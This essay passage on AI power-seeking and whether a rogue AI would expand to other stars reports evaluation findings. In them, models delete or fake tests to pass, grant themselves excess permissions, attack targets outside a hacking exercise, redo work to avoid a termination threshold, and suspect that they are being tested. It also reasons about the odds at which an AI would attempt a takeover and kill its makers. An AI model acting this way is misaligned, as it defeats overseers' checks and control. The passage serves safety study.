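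In half of the runs, the researchers threatened to terminate the model if its pass rate ended up below 70%. By itself, this threat did not raise the rate of power-seeking, which was 1% with it and 2% without. It did affect Claude Opus 4.6, which, with its pass rate at 69%, went back to repair tasks it had failed and openly wrote that it was doing so to get above the threshold. This is a kind of self-preservation, but the model pursued it by doing more of the assigned work.

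AI companies can test their models on a much larger scale. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to AI agents and had a new model, GPT-6 Astra, redo the last step of each. An AI monitor then graded Astra's actions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report OpenAI released with the model in September, lists 34 actions (0.06%) that a reasonable user would strongly object to. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had 73. In one of Astra's cases, a user asked for a helper that would run hourly to fix failing code, and Astra, without asking, gave it much wider permissions than it needed. The monitor gave neither model its most severe grade, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. OpenAI thinks misbehaviour in coding generally comes from models being too eager to finish the task and assuming that anything not clearly forbidden is allowed.

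The British government's AI Security Institute has built 297 scenarios in which a model works as a researcher inside an AI company. In some of them, the research would threaten the model's continued operation. According to OpenAI, the institute found no sabotage by Astra in tests of this type. Astra did worse in simulated hacking exercises. It attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly disallowed internet access.

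### Knowing that it is a test

Low rates of misbehaviour are reassuring only if models behave the same way when nobody is testing them. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs that a model suspected a test in only 11 of their 1,680 runs, though a model could suspect one without writing it down. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found stated suspicions much more often, in 41% of samples at a high setting for reasoning effort and 51% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that, given this high level of awareness and the limited time for testing, the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

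Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra sometimes correctly noticed that the hacking exercises were simulated, and it may have attacked the outside targets because it thought they weren't real. The institute is running further experiments to find out. In earlier security incidents, however, models from other companies mistook parts of a real environment for a simulation, then acted outside their limits.

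### Working for the score

Most of these results fit a model that has learned to pursue success at tasks or good scores, which are more modest goals than power. Such a model would resist shutdown when it had work left, take a shortcut when the proper route failed, and leave useless credits alone.

Cheating helps to distinguish a desire to do a task from a desire to score well on it. When GPT-5 mini couldn't build database software in the Linux experiment, it made a fake that produced the answers needed to pass the automatic tests. The fake was useless to anyone who needed a database, so a desire to pass the tests can explain it but a desire to complete the job can't. After struggling with another task for 15 turns, GPT-5.2 deleted the test. Grok 4 Fast typically gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns and never cheated, which suggests that cheating takes persistence as well as skill.

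OpenAI found a similar pattern in hacking exercises chosen because they were extremely difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, made a substantial attack on an off-limits system to get the answer in 55% of attempts, while Astra never did. OpenAI penalises cheating during training, which may have taught Astra not to cheat even in unfamiliar situations. But penalties can also teach a model to cheat only where it doesn't expect anyone to notice. Although OpenAI built the test to see whether the effect of training carried over, Astra's result doesn't show which of these happened.

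A desire for good scores might be easy to satisfy. Some AI safety researchers therefore propose that developers find out what their models want and provide it when doing so takes few resources, as long as the models don't appear to be undermining human control. A small bonus for good work would give the models a reason to keep trying.

Suppose an AI cares only about its score on each task, from 0 to 1, and earns 0.6 on average by working honestly. If it seized control, it could give itself a 1, but if it tried and failed, it would get a 0. It does better to try whenever its chance of success is above 60%. Now suppose the developers promise it 0.95 on every task where they don't catch it subverting them, and it is 90% sure they will keep the promise. If it expects a 0 when they break it, its expected score from cooperating is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86, so it does better to attempt a takeover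 only if its chance of success is above about 86%.

The proposal has several weaknesses. The AI may not believe the promise, or it may become lazy. If it also has a small, hidden ambition that would take a lot of resources to satisfy, giving it everything else it wants could leave that ambition driving its behavior. A superintelligence that was 99% sure of winning would still have reason to take over in this example. Proponents of such deals accept this, and intend them mainly for the weaker systems that would help make later ones safe.

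A superintelligence that wanted only good scores could therefore destroy its makers to stop them from lowering its scores or switching it off. After that, it would need almost nothing more if it wanted full marks on a finished task, but it could use any amount of computing power if it wanted its total score to keep growing. Today's experiments don't distinguish between these two desires, because the tasks end before they would lead to different behavior.

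### What would count as evidence

All of these experiments used short tasks set by people, and none found an open-ended drive to accumulate resources. Azarm and colleagues allowed up to 25 turns per task, and acknowledge that this may be too short for instrumental goals to emerge. They found power-seeking in 8.7% of tasks that took a model 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those that took five or fewer. Such behaviour may be more likely to develop over longer tasks, or models may take more drastic measures on hard tasks, which also take more turns. The office tasks were also short, and involved no live users, long-running memory or irreversible consequences.

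The finding that models almost never took a useless shortcut is evidence against a general tendency to seek resources. It is much weaker evidence against the expansion argument, because an AI that ignores credits it can't use might still strip an asteroid belt of its metal if the metal would help it achieve its goal.

The expansion argument would gain real support if a model kept acquiring money or computing power after it had finished its work and had no further instructions. The evidence would be stronger still if the model accepted lower scores to do this, or resumed it in later sessions while working on unrelated tasks. If a model resisted shutdown after its task was over, that would be evidence of a lasting desire to survive, but not of a desire to expand.

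An experiment would count against the argument only if it gave a highly capable model an open-ended job, such as proving as many theorems as possible, and left it running for months with plenty of unguarded computing power within reach. If the model showed no sign of suspecting a test, understood that more computers would mean more theorems, and still used only the computers it had, that would be good evidence that training can produce a capable agent without the desire to expand.

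## Would it spread beyond its home star, or stop?

Once its makers are gone, a rogue AI would have access to far more energy and metal in its planetary system than any species has ever used. Whether it spreads to other stars depends partly on its goals and partly on what it could lose by going. The case for staying is stronger than it first appears, though much of it applies only to particular kinds of AI.

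### Goals that one solar system can satisfy

An AI with a modest goal, such as proving one theorem or keeping one car red, could achieve it with a tiny share of its star's light. Real systems may well have goals like this, and Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* names the desire for high scores as the leading candidate.

Great ability doesn't require broad ambition either, as ordinary chess programs show. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* points out that an agent can have preferences about its own actions as well as their results. So a perfectly consistent AI could refuse to ever send a copy of itself to another star, no matter what it would gain by doing so.

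In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, a section of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI with many goals, most of them easy to satisfy, would still want the rest of the universe if a single one stayed unmet. They give the example of a diver whose air runs out, who will fight to reach the surface, though hardly anyone on land hoards oxygen canisters. If the same diver also wants to make the world better and never runs out of ways to do it, the two wishes together are insatiable. An AI would also want more if it had a goal it could never be quite certain of having achieved, or something it wished to defend until the end of time, since aliens might turn up in a few million years. Even an AI that cared only about painting a car red could spend extra energy on checking the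 paint and building defences around the car.

*It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* also argues that laziness probably wouldn't hold an AI back. A lazy AI could create a tireless servant, as a person who hates work might if given the chance, and that servant might spread to other stars. The paper acknowledges that such analogies simplify its real reason, a prediction that a mind that just pushes towards its goals is simpler and more stable than one that pushes a little and stops. This prediction is based on what the paper describes as a recurring lesson of research so far, so it is an informed guess about superintelligence and doesn't rule out an AI that stays lazy.

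### When is a little more certainty worth a star?

The red car example tests whether a single goal is enough to make an AI spread. Suppose the AI scores 1 if the car stays red for ever and 0 if it doesn't, so the goal is bounded. Suppose it already has a 99.9999% chance of success. Most people would stop there, but a strict maximiser would use whatever it doesn't need at home to reduce the remaining one-in-a-million chance of failure, because it has no other use for the universe.

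Let $q$ be the remaining chance of failure, $f$ the fraction of that chance that a base at another star would remove, and $r$ the chance that founding the base ruins everything, perhaps because the copy in charge of it turns hostile. The AI does better to go if

$$f\,q > r$$

If $q$ is one in a million and a base would halve it, the base lowers $q$ by one in two million. The AI should then launch if the risk $r$ is one in ten million, but stay at home if $r$ is one in a million.

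How far such an AI would spread depends on what it is guarding against. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (Vallstrom, 2026) gives the formula for independent safeguards: if each works with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ works with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. If each base is a safeguard with $p = 0.9$, the first gives a 90% chance of success, the second adds 9 percentage points, and the third adds 0.9. The tenth adds less than a billionth to the probability. If each base also carries a one-in-a-million risk of disaster, the AI stops after six, because a seventh would add more risk than protection. If the risk is one in a trillion, it stops after twelve. Making the probes a million times safer therefore adds only six of the galaxy's more than one hundred billion stars.

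The AI would expand much further if it feared a rival. Suppose it expects to lose to any rival that holds more stars than it does, and that the chance of ever meeting a rival with more than $n$ stars is $1/n$. Adding one more star then lowers the danger by about $1/n^2$, a benefit that shrinks far more slowly than in the previous example. If adding each star carries a risk of one in a trillion, the AI keeps expanding until it has about a million stars.

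An open-ended wish for more stars, even a very weak one, is a still stronger reason to expand. Suppose a secure home is worth 1 to the AI and each extra star adds a trillionth. A hundred billion stars would add 0.1, and to get them the AI would accept a chance of up to about 9% of losing everything. So Yudkowsky and Soares are right that one unmet preference can be enough, provided that its value keeps growing in proportion to the number of stars. Their argument is weaker for an AI that merely wants to be more certain, because it would fill a galaxy only if it could nearly eliminate the risks of expansion.

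Even an AI whose goals could be fully satisfied would be dangerous to its creators. Yudkowsky and Soares note that it would start work on its creators' planet, and that the most straightforward way to get what it wanted might make the planet uninhabitable. It could kill its creators, then stay at its home star and never harm a distant species.

### Diminishing returns

Many goals fall between those that can be fully met, such as wanting a car to be red, and those that never weaken however much is achieved. For these goals, more is always better, but each addition matters less than the last. Vallstrom thinks this could explain why nobody seems to have colonised whole galaxies.

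Vallstrom counts returns as diminishing only if they grow more slowly than every root of the resources put in (the square root, the cube root and so on), which in practice usually means about as fast as a logarithm. Human well-being seems to rise with income in roughly this way, and in wealthy nations, using more resources often adds little to it. Vallstrom adds that research has become less productive over time, and that extra machines help less and less with hard computing problems. The theorem-proving AI would face this last limit, since it may need vastly more computers to prove slightly harder theorems.

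Suppose the AI's satisfaction rises by the same amount each time its holdings double. Going from one star to a hundred billion takes about 37 doublings, so gaining the whole galaxy adds only about 37 times as much satisfaction as gaining a second star. This diminishing benefit doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to stop, because it builds probes from the same holdings. If a probe uses a thousandth of a star's resources and brings in a whole star, the AI ends up with more than it had, which it prefers, however slightly. To stop expanding, it would need another reason that doesn't shrink along with the benefit, such as danger to its home or concern for someone else.

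Vallstrom's paper suggests that concern for others might keep an AI from spreading. It argues that evolution favours cooperation, in AIs as well as in animals, and that cooperative societies would want a good reason before doing something as disruptive as harvesting a galaxy. In one of its examples, a hunter-gatherer with more food than she needs shares it with another who found none, and who does the same for her when their luck is reversed. Sharing like this benefits partners who may need each other later. A rogue AI that has killed its makers has no such partner, unless it expects to meet other AIs as strong as itself.

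Danger is a more plausible reason for the AI to stop. In the earlier example, each star added a trillionth, and the AI would risk a 9% chance of ruin to gain the galaxy. If each doubling of its number of stars adds a trillionth instead, the AI would accept only about a one in 27 billion chance of ruin. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes that companies train AIs to value resources in this way, so that an AI would take $40 for sure over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The hope is that a misaligned AI would then accept a modest payment rather than risk a rebellion.

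Like the offer of high scores, this wouldn't restrain an AI that was nearly certain to succeed, as Forethought concedes. The AI in this scenario did rebel, so either it wasn't averse to risk or it saw little risk in fighting its makers. In the second case, it could still be very wary of any possible threat to what it had won.

### Wanting results soon

Impatience could keep an AI at home even if it wanted as much as possible. An AI that cared only about what happened this year would have no reason to launch a probe to another star, because the probe couldn't arrive in time. Developers can encourage this short-sightedness through training. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* describes a method called MONA, which rewards an agent based on the immediate result of each step and an overseer's opinion of that step, rather than on the step's later consequences.

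Milder impatience would do much less to stop an AI from spreading. An AI that discounted the future by 1% a year would need a 20,000-fold return after a 1,000-year wait. A large ship carrying a modest cargo couldn't provide that, but a ten-kilogram seed that could grow into an industry around a new star could, because a star like the Sun takes less than a trillionth of a second to give off the energy needed to send such a seed at a hundredth of the speed of light.

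The discount rate may also fall as the wait gets longer. Vallstrom notes that humans, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically, marking a reward down steeply for the first delay and less steeply for later ones. If an AI divides the value of a reward $t$ years away by $1 + 0.01t$, its discount rate starts at 1% a year, but a reward 1,000 years away keeps 9% of its value, compared with 0.004% under a steady 1% rate. An AI that had picked up its impatience from people might therefore be willing to wait for rewards from other stars.

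An extremely short-sighted AI is unlikely to have overthrown a civilisation. It could have taken a sudden opportunity, but a plan that took years would have required some patience.

### Taking control of the reward

Reinforcement learning might produce an AI that wants the reward itself. Once the AI controlled the mechanism that delivers the reward, it could set the reward to the maximum and ignore everything else. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments on rats in the 1950s. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) recounts that the rats, which had electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains, stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food.

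The economist Noah Smith takes this further in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025). He argues that an AI that could rewrite its own goals could make itself perfectly content with what it had, and would then have no use for endless water, energy or land. He sees the beginnings of this in people, whose consumption has shifted from goods towards services as they have become richer.

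Smith's argument requires the AI to want contentment. The theorem-proving AI wants to prove theorems, so it would refuse to make itself content, just as it would refuse to press a button that made it stop caring about theorems. *Superintelligence and wireheading* starts from the same distinction between agents that seek reward and agents whose goals concern the outside world. But it suggests that the second kind could also end up wireheading if one part of their program became much more capable than the rest.

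An AI that wants only its reward might stop doing anything, as *What is wireheading* notes, or might act to prevent others from interrupting it. Once its makers are gone, it also matters whether the AI wants the maximum reward now or an ever-growing total. If it wants a growing total, it would want fuel for when its star burns out.

Some people have suggested in online discussions that such an AI would be safest if it fled into empty space with its reward button and a large battery, where nobody would bother it. It would then leave its home star without harvesting energy from other stars. But the battery would run down, so an AI that cared equally about every future year would eventually have a reason to store more energy.

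### Copies that it can't call back

An AI that spreads to other stars has to put an intelligent system in charge at each of them. The obvious choice is a copy of itself, but a copy that controls its own star is also the most dangerous rival the AI could create. If a copy 1,000 light years away goes wrong, news of it takes 1,000 years to reach home and any response takes another 1,000 to get back, which gives the copy 2,000 years to build defences and more copies.

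Copying files without errors is easy, since computers can compare the copy with the original. Keeping a copy's goals the same is harder, because a useful copy has to learn about its surroundings and redesign its machines, and perhaps itself, for thousands of years without help. If only one copy in a billion ended up with different goals, an AI that sent a copy to each of a hundred billion stars would still produce about a hundred such copies, and each could start spreading for its own purposes. Copies whose changes made them spread faster would gradually take a larger share of the galaxy.

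Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, replies that the danger of uncontrolled copying is a reason to control the copying. Probes could obey a limit on how many descendants they make, be checked by nearby machines, and shut down under conditions set in advance. Three independent checks that each missed one bad copy in a thousand would together miss only one in a billion. Probes could also be simple devices that don't copy themselves.

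The checks would have to be independent, though, and machines from one maker may share the same blind spots. Ivliev also assumes that the civilisation that launches the probes can still terminate each one. That ability would be of little use 1,000 light years away unless the means of termination travels with the probe and still follows its makers' instructions. Ivliev doesn't estimate how often such safeguards would fail.

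The risk of losing control of its copies is probably the best reason for a cautious AI to stay at home, because it affects almost any goal. It matters most to an AI whose goal is already nearly met. An AI with an open-ended goal might accept losing a hundred stars to rebel copies to gain a hundred billion others, as long as it expected to contain the rebels. Once expansion has begun, a loss of control is bad for a distant species, because the original AI could no longer stop it.

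### Backups instead of an empire

Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, was responding to a May 2026 article by the Russian astrophysicist Sergei Popov. According to Ivliev, Popov expects civilisations to become too complex for people to manage and to hand more of their big decisions to AI. Rational AI advisers would drop plans to colonise the galaxy if people's main reasons for going were romance or prestige.

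This may well be true of a civilisation with AI advisers. It is less relevant to a rogue AI, because the argument that it would expand never depended on prestige. Ivliev objects more generally that an action is rational only relative to a goal. A wish to survive or preserve knowledge could justify sending something to other stars even if founding an empire would be pointless.

Ivliev's alternative is quiet expansion. The machines would be small, spend most of their time dormant, and carry archives, instruments and equipment to repair themselves with local material. They would choose their targets carefully and might avoid living worlds. A civilisation that sent one probe a year for 10,000 years could reach all of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be a million to a billion sites within a few million years.

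The growth Ivliev calls bounded would continue until the probes ran out of stars or obeyed an order to stop, as long as each probe made more than one descendant on average. Even with few descendants per probe, twenty doublings would turn one probe into a million. Vallstrom points out that crowding would slow the growth, because most new probes would find the nearest stars taken, but the frontier would still move outwards.

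Ivliev expresses the case for backups as a simple test. Let $p$ be the chance, per billion years, of a catastrophe that destroys a civilisation confined to one place, $V$ the value it places on its own survival and knowledge, and $c$ what the backups cost. Sending backups is rational if

$$pV > c$$

Since $c$ is tiny for a civilisation that can already build in space, almost any risk of catastrophe is enough. But the test assumes that backups remove the danger completely and create none of their own. If they remove only a fraction $s$ of it, and bring a new chance $r$ that the copies themselves cause the catastrophe, the condition becomes

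$$(sp - r)V > c$$

When $r$ is larger than $sp$, the left side is negative, and no value of $V$ is large enough to justify spreading. An AI that considered its copies a greater danger than its own star should therefore stay put, however much it cared about surviving.

A backup also has to preserve what the AI values. A second computer around another star can keep proving theorems if the first is destroyed, but it cannot preserve a particular red car that the AI values on its home planet. Several of the motives Ivliev lists, such as saving genomes and observing rare living worlds, are those of a civilisation that cares about life. A rogue AI might share only the interest in survival, knowledge, computing power and future options.

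An AI could expand quietly into a distant species' system without doing it any harm. A dormant probe on an asteroid, for example, would take nothing that anyone would miss. But if the AI later found a use for more energy, the probe could turn out to be the first step towards harvesting, because the machines would already be in place.

### Is one expander enough?

The dispute over self-replicating probes long predates the current worry about AI. Ivliev traces it to the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued in 1980 that such probes could explore the whole galaxy and concluded that intelligent aliens probably don't exist. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that unrestrained probes could spread dangerously through the galaxy, so advanced civilisations might avoid building them.

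Sagan and Newman give a wise civilisation a good reason not to release the probes. Tipler's side can reply that it takes only one civilisation that is unwise or trusts its own safeguards too much. Others could try to enforce a ban, but that would require placing machines near a great many stars, which is itself a form of expansion.

Ivliev uses the same reasoning against every theory in which advanced civilisations stay at home. Even if most refused to expand, a single old one that did could seed a large region over millions of years. Vallstrom agrees that one society should be able to fill a galaxy quickly, and therefore has to suggest that *all* old societies and AIs behave alike because the same pressures act on them.

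The argument depends on numbers. If each of $N$ rogue AIs independently has a chance $e$ of expanding, the chance that at least one does so is

$$1-(1-e)^N$$

If $e$ is 1%, this is 1% for one AI and more than 99% for 500. This assumes the AIs are independent. If there is a 50% chance that some common fact keeps them all at home, such as that copies always rebel, adding more AIs can't raise the result above 50%. An expander also needs working probes and enough time, and nobody else can have stopped it.

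Berezin (2019), in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions*, adds competition to the argument. If one agent pauses its growth for safety, another will take advantage, so they must all keep growing. The paper also reaches the much stranger conclusion that rival agents would build up hoards until the hoards collapsed into black holes. A rogue AI with no rivals would be a civilisation consisting of a single agent, and the paper explicitly leaves open what such a civilisation would do.

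The existence of bolder AIs elsewhere is therefore no evidence that a given AI will leave home. A version of the argument can still apply to a single AI over time, because it would have to keep choosing to stay, and even one departure can't easily be undone. Suppose that in each million years there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the AI changes its mind or loses control of one of its machines. Over a billion years, the chance that something leaves is about 63%. An AI that was very good at preserving its goals and policing its machines could bring this chance close to zero, and it would have strong reasons to try.

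If 99 in 100 rogue AIs never leave their home star, a distant species is much less likely to be visited by one. But any AI that does send probes to that species' star is an exception, so it will probably be more patient or more ambitious than the average rogue AI, or more confident that it can control its copies.

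## How fast could it harvest other worlds, and what does delay cost?

An AI would need a great deal of energy before it could leave its home star. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed account of how to get it. Armstrong and Sandberg worked out how humanity could send probes to every galaxy within its reach, in order to estimate how many galaxies could have sent probes to ours by now. A rogue AI could follow the same plan.

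They use exploratory engineering, which means considering any machine that known physics allows and that people could plausibly build one day. They assume that people will eventually be able to do on purpose whatever nature does, and to automate any task they can perform. An acorn is in effect a small solar-powered machine that builds a factory for making acorns, so they count self-copying machines as feasible.

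### Taking Mercury apart

The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power mines and launchers that throw ore into space. Factories there turn the ore into thin mirrors and place them in orbit around the Sun. The mirrors concentrate sunlight and beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining, and they eventually form a Dyson swarm. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight reaching the mirrors becomes usable power, a tenth of this power goes into lifting material, half the material is suitable for collectors, and turning ore into working collectors takes five years.

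These assumptions imply very fast growth. A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance receives about 9,000 watts, of which 300 go into lifting material off the planet. Lifting a kilogram takes about nine megajoules, so 300 watts lifts roughly a tonne a year. Half of that is usable, and a square metre of collector weighs 3.9 kilograms. Each square metre therefore lifts enough material for about 135 more every year, which arrive after a five-year delay.

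To surround the Sun, the swarm has to grow from 1 square kilometre to about $4.2\times10^{16}$:

$$\log_2(4.2\times10^{16}) \approx 55 \text{ doublings}$$

After 29 doublings, the collectors would have the area of the Earth's surface and catch about one part in 80 million of the Sun's light. After 45, they would catch a thousandth of the light, and the last ten doublings would capture the rest. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. If the final collectors take five more years, the average doubling takes about eight months. Anyone living nearby would get little warning, because the Sun would have dimmed by only about 0.1% seven years before the collectors were complete.

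The swarm needs less than 0.1% of the mass of the Sun's planets, so an AI could build one without mining an inhabited world, though it might still cut off that world's sunlight.

The energy budget is consistent with known physics, since the Sun gives off enough energy in about 80 minutes to pull Mercury apart completely. The engineering is an assumption, above all that machines could make every one of their own parts from Mercury's rock. Armstrong and Sandberg also leave open how to cool the planet's hot core while digging it up. But the conclusion holds even if growth is much slower than assumed. If each doubling took ten years, the swarm would take 550 years. If each took 500 years, the time Robert Freitas's cautious 1980 design for a self-copying probe needs to make one copy, the swarm would take about 27,500 years, which is still much less than the time it takes to cross the galaxy.

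### Launching the probes, and stopping them

Armstrong and Sandberg divide each probe into a replicator, which copies itself on arrival, and a rocket to slow it down. They give the replicator a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms, and take the 500 tonnes of Freitas's design as an upper limit. Fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns powered by the swarm, would accelerate the probe, so it would need fuel only for braking.

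Even that takes a lot of fuel. If $v$ is the cruising speed, $c$ the speed of light and $w$ a measure of how fast the exhaust leaves the rocket, then

$$\frac{\text{mass at launch}}{\text{mass on arrival}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(v/c)}{w/c}\right)$$

For a nuclear fission rocket, $w$ is about 4% of the speed of light. A probe that has to stop from half the speed of light must start out about a million times heavier than the replicator it delivers, compared with only 12 or 13 times heavier if it stops from a tenth of the speed of light. Braking is therefore a much smaller problem for an AI willing to travel slowly between nearby stars.

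The launch times below assume that the whole output of the swarm goes into sending probes to every galaxy within reach.

| Speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Probe mass (30 g replicator) | Galaxies within reach | Launch time (30 g) | Launch time (500 tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
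| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The fission figures assume that the rocket extracts 90% of the energy theoretically available, whereas current reactor designs could extract a little over 50%. At 50%, the probe's mass would rise from 35 tonnes to more than 3,000 tonnes, but the launch time would rise from half an hour to only about two days.

The size of the replicator matters more. With 500-tonne replicators, the fission plan would need around 40,000 times as much uranium as Armstrong and Sandberg expect Mercury to contain, so the AI would have to use fusion instead. Armstrong and Sandberg are probably right that energy would not stop a civilisation with a Dyson swarm. It is much less certain that anyone can make a machine that weighs as much as a few coins, lands on an asteroid and builds an industry there.

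The launcher is also assumed technology. Even a gun as long as the distance from Earth to the Sun would have to accelerate a probe at more than 9,000 times Earth's gravity to get it to half the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg mention lasers and particle beams as ways to push a probe without a long barrel.

### Dust and wear

At 99% of the speed of light, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a probe can survive a blow of that size but nothing bigger. The number of probes they need to send for one to arrive is

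$$R = e^{dA\rho}$$

where $d$ is the distance, $A$ the area the probe presents to the dust, and $\rho$ the number of dangerous grains in each unit of space. For the farthest galaxies, they get 31 and round it up to 40.

Because these quantities are in the exponent, small errors have enormous effects. With ten times as much dust, $R$ would rise from 31 to about 700 trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg name dust and rocket efficiency as the weakest points of the design, and say this much dust would make it hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies. They also assume the probe folds up so that only one square centimetre faces the dust. In that shape, 35 tonnes of uranium would be a rod about 18 kilometres long. A shorter, wider probe would need a shield, such as a lightweight screen flying ahead of it, and their calculation doesn't include one.

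Slower travel reduces the danger from dust. At 10% of the speed of light, a probe of the same toughness could survive a grain about 1,200 times heavier. Gas and dust are thicker inside galaxies than between them, but trips within a galaxy are much shorter.

But slower probes have to last longer. A probe with a one-in-a-million chance each year of breaking down for good would have a one-in-10,000 chance of failing on a ten-light-year trip, which takes a century at 10% of the speed of light. At the same speed, a trip to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy at 2.5 million light years away, would take 25 million years, and only about one probe in 70 billion would arrive. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that a payload that can lie inert between stars can also lie inert between galaxies, but this holds only if the payload hardly decays at all or can repair itself on the way.

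Copying also adds risk. If each generation of probes has a one-in-10,000 chance of picking up a serious fault that its descendants inherit, then after 10,000 generations about 63% of lineages will have at least one. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid most of this risk by aiming probes straight at distant targets, so that two or three generations reach nearly every star. Longer flights require fewer generations of copying but put more wear on the machinery, so a careful AI would have to balance the two.

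### Crossing the Milky Way

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. If probes stop for 500 years to copy themselves, as in Freitas's design, the crossing time depends on how far they fly between stops.

| Speed (share of light speed) | No stops | Stop every 1,000 light years | Stop every 10 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 million years | 10.05 million years | 15 million years |
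| 10% | 1 million years | 1.05 million years | 6 million years |
| 50% | 200,000 years | 250,000 years | 5.2 million years |

If probes stop for 500 years every ten light years, the frontier cannot average more than 2% of the speed of light, however fast they fly. Even so, the longest crossing in the table takes a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age, which is more than ten billion years. Probes sent straight to a species 1,000 light years from the AI's home would take between 2,000 and 100,000 years to arrive.

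Stopping at galaxies along the way would hardly slow probes down. In *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, the physicist Olson (2017) took the positions of 44,215 galaxies from a computer simulation of the universe and modelled probes hopping between them, at most 60 million light years at a time. The shortest routes were on average about 1% longer than straight lines. At a tenth of the speed of light, the longest hop takes 600 million years, so spending another 500 years building new probes makes almost no difference to the travel time.

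### What waiting costs

A delay costs an AI some galaxies for ever, because the space between distant galaxies is expanding and the expansion is accelerating. The philosopher Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, sets out the geometry. Let $a(t)$ be the scale of space at time $t$ compared with today. Measured by today's distances, a probe that leaves now and keeps up a speed $v$ can never get farther than

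$$D = \int_{\text{now}}^{\infty} \frac{v}{a(t)}\,dt$$

In the far future, $a(t)$ will double about every 12 billion years. Measured at today's scale, the distance the probe covers will halve from one such period to the next, so the total distance on that scale is finite.

At the speed of light, $D$ is 16.5 billion light years. Ord estimates that this region holds about 20 billion galaxies. A probe travelling at a tenth of that speed can go a tenth as far in every direction, so it can reach a thousandth as many galaxies, or about 20 million. To get that far, it must maintain its speed, because the expansion of the universe slows a coasting probe and can halve its range. Armstrong and Sandberg find fewer reachable galaxies at each speed partly because they assume that probes coast.

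The edge of the reachable region moves inwards by about one light year a year. A one-year delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, or one part in five billion of the total. A one-month delay loses a quarter of a galaxy on average, or one part in 60 billion, though galaxies pass out of reach in whole groups. Based on Ord's range for the number of stars within reach, a one-month delay loses between 17 billion and 1.7 trillion stars.

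Delay therefore loses an enormous number of stars but only a tiny share of the total. Waiting a million years loses about 0.02% of the galaxies, 100 million years about 2%, and a billion years about 20%. Ord concludes that there is little reason to rush, because a year's wait would be worthwhile if it made the probes faster, or the project more likely to succeed, by one part in five billion. The shares are almost the same for slower probes. An AI limited to a tenth of the speed of light would lose about one galaxy every three centuries.

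These losses apply only if the whole expansion is delayed. An AI that postponed harvesting one star while its probes kept spreading would lose only what it could have done with that star in the meantime. An AI that had no goals beyond its own galaxy would lose no territory, because gravity holds the Milky Way and its near neighbours together.

An AI that collects matter quickly may still have reason to wait before using it. Stars waste energy as they burn, but Ord notes that they radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light. That loss matters little to an AI that can extract energy from the rest, for instance by dropping matter into black holes. Waiting could even help with computing, because erasing a bit of information takes less energy at lower temperatures and space is cooling. An AI like the theorem-prover might therefore collect matter early and leave most of it unused for hundreds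 of billions of years.

All of this assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, stays constant. If the expansion stopped accelerating, an AI could reach an unlimited number of galaxies and would lose none by delaying. If dark energy grew stronger, it could eventually tear galaxies apart, and an AI would have good reason to hurry.

### Olson's model of many expanders

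Ord's figures for delay leave out rivals. Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, models a universe in which expanding civilizations appear at random and spread as spheres. Olson gives an accident with a self-improving AI as one possible origin of such a civilization.

The model has five main parameters:

- the rate at which expanders appear in a given volume of space
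- the speed of their probes
- the delay between the first probe's arrival and full use of the local matter
- the share of matter they can use
- the rate at which they turn it into energy.

If every expander behaves alike and the delay is negligible, the share of the universe still untouched at time $t$ is

$$g(t) = \exp\!\left(-\int_0^t f(t')\,V(t',t)\,dt'\right)$$

Here $f(t')$ is the rate at which expanders appear at an earlier time $t'$, and $V(t',t)$ is the volume each one has swept by time $t$. The integral is the average number of expanders whose spheres have reached a given place. If the average is one, 37% of space is still untouched, and if it is two, about 14% is.

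The volume that expanders fill grows as the cube of their speed, so making probes ten times faster fills as much space as making expanders a thousand times more common. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, finds the same pattern using a simpler model with only a rate, a speed and a starting date. In that model, one expander per million galaxies would have been enough to fill half the universe by now at a tenth of the speed of light, and one per billion would have been enough near the speed of light. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* (2020) also treats speed and rate of appearance as the two essential parameters.

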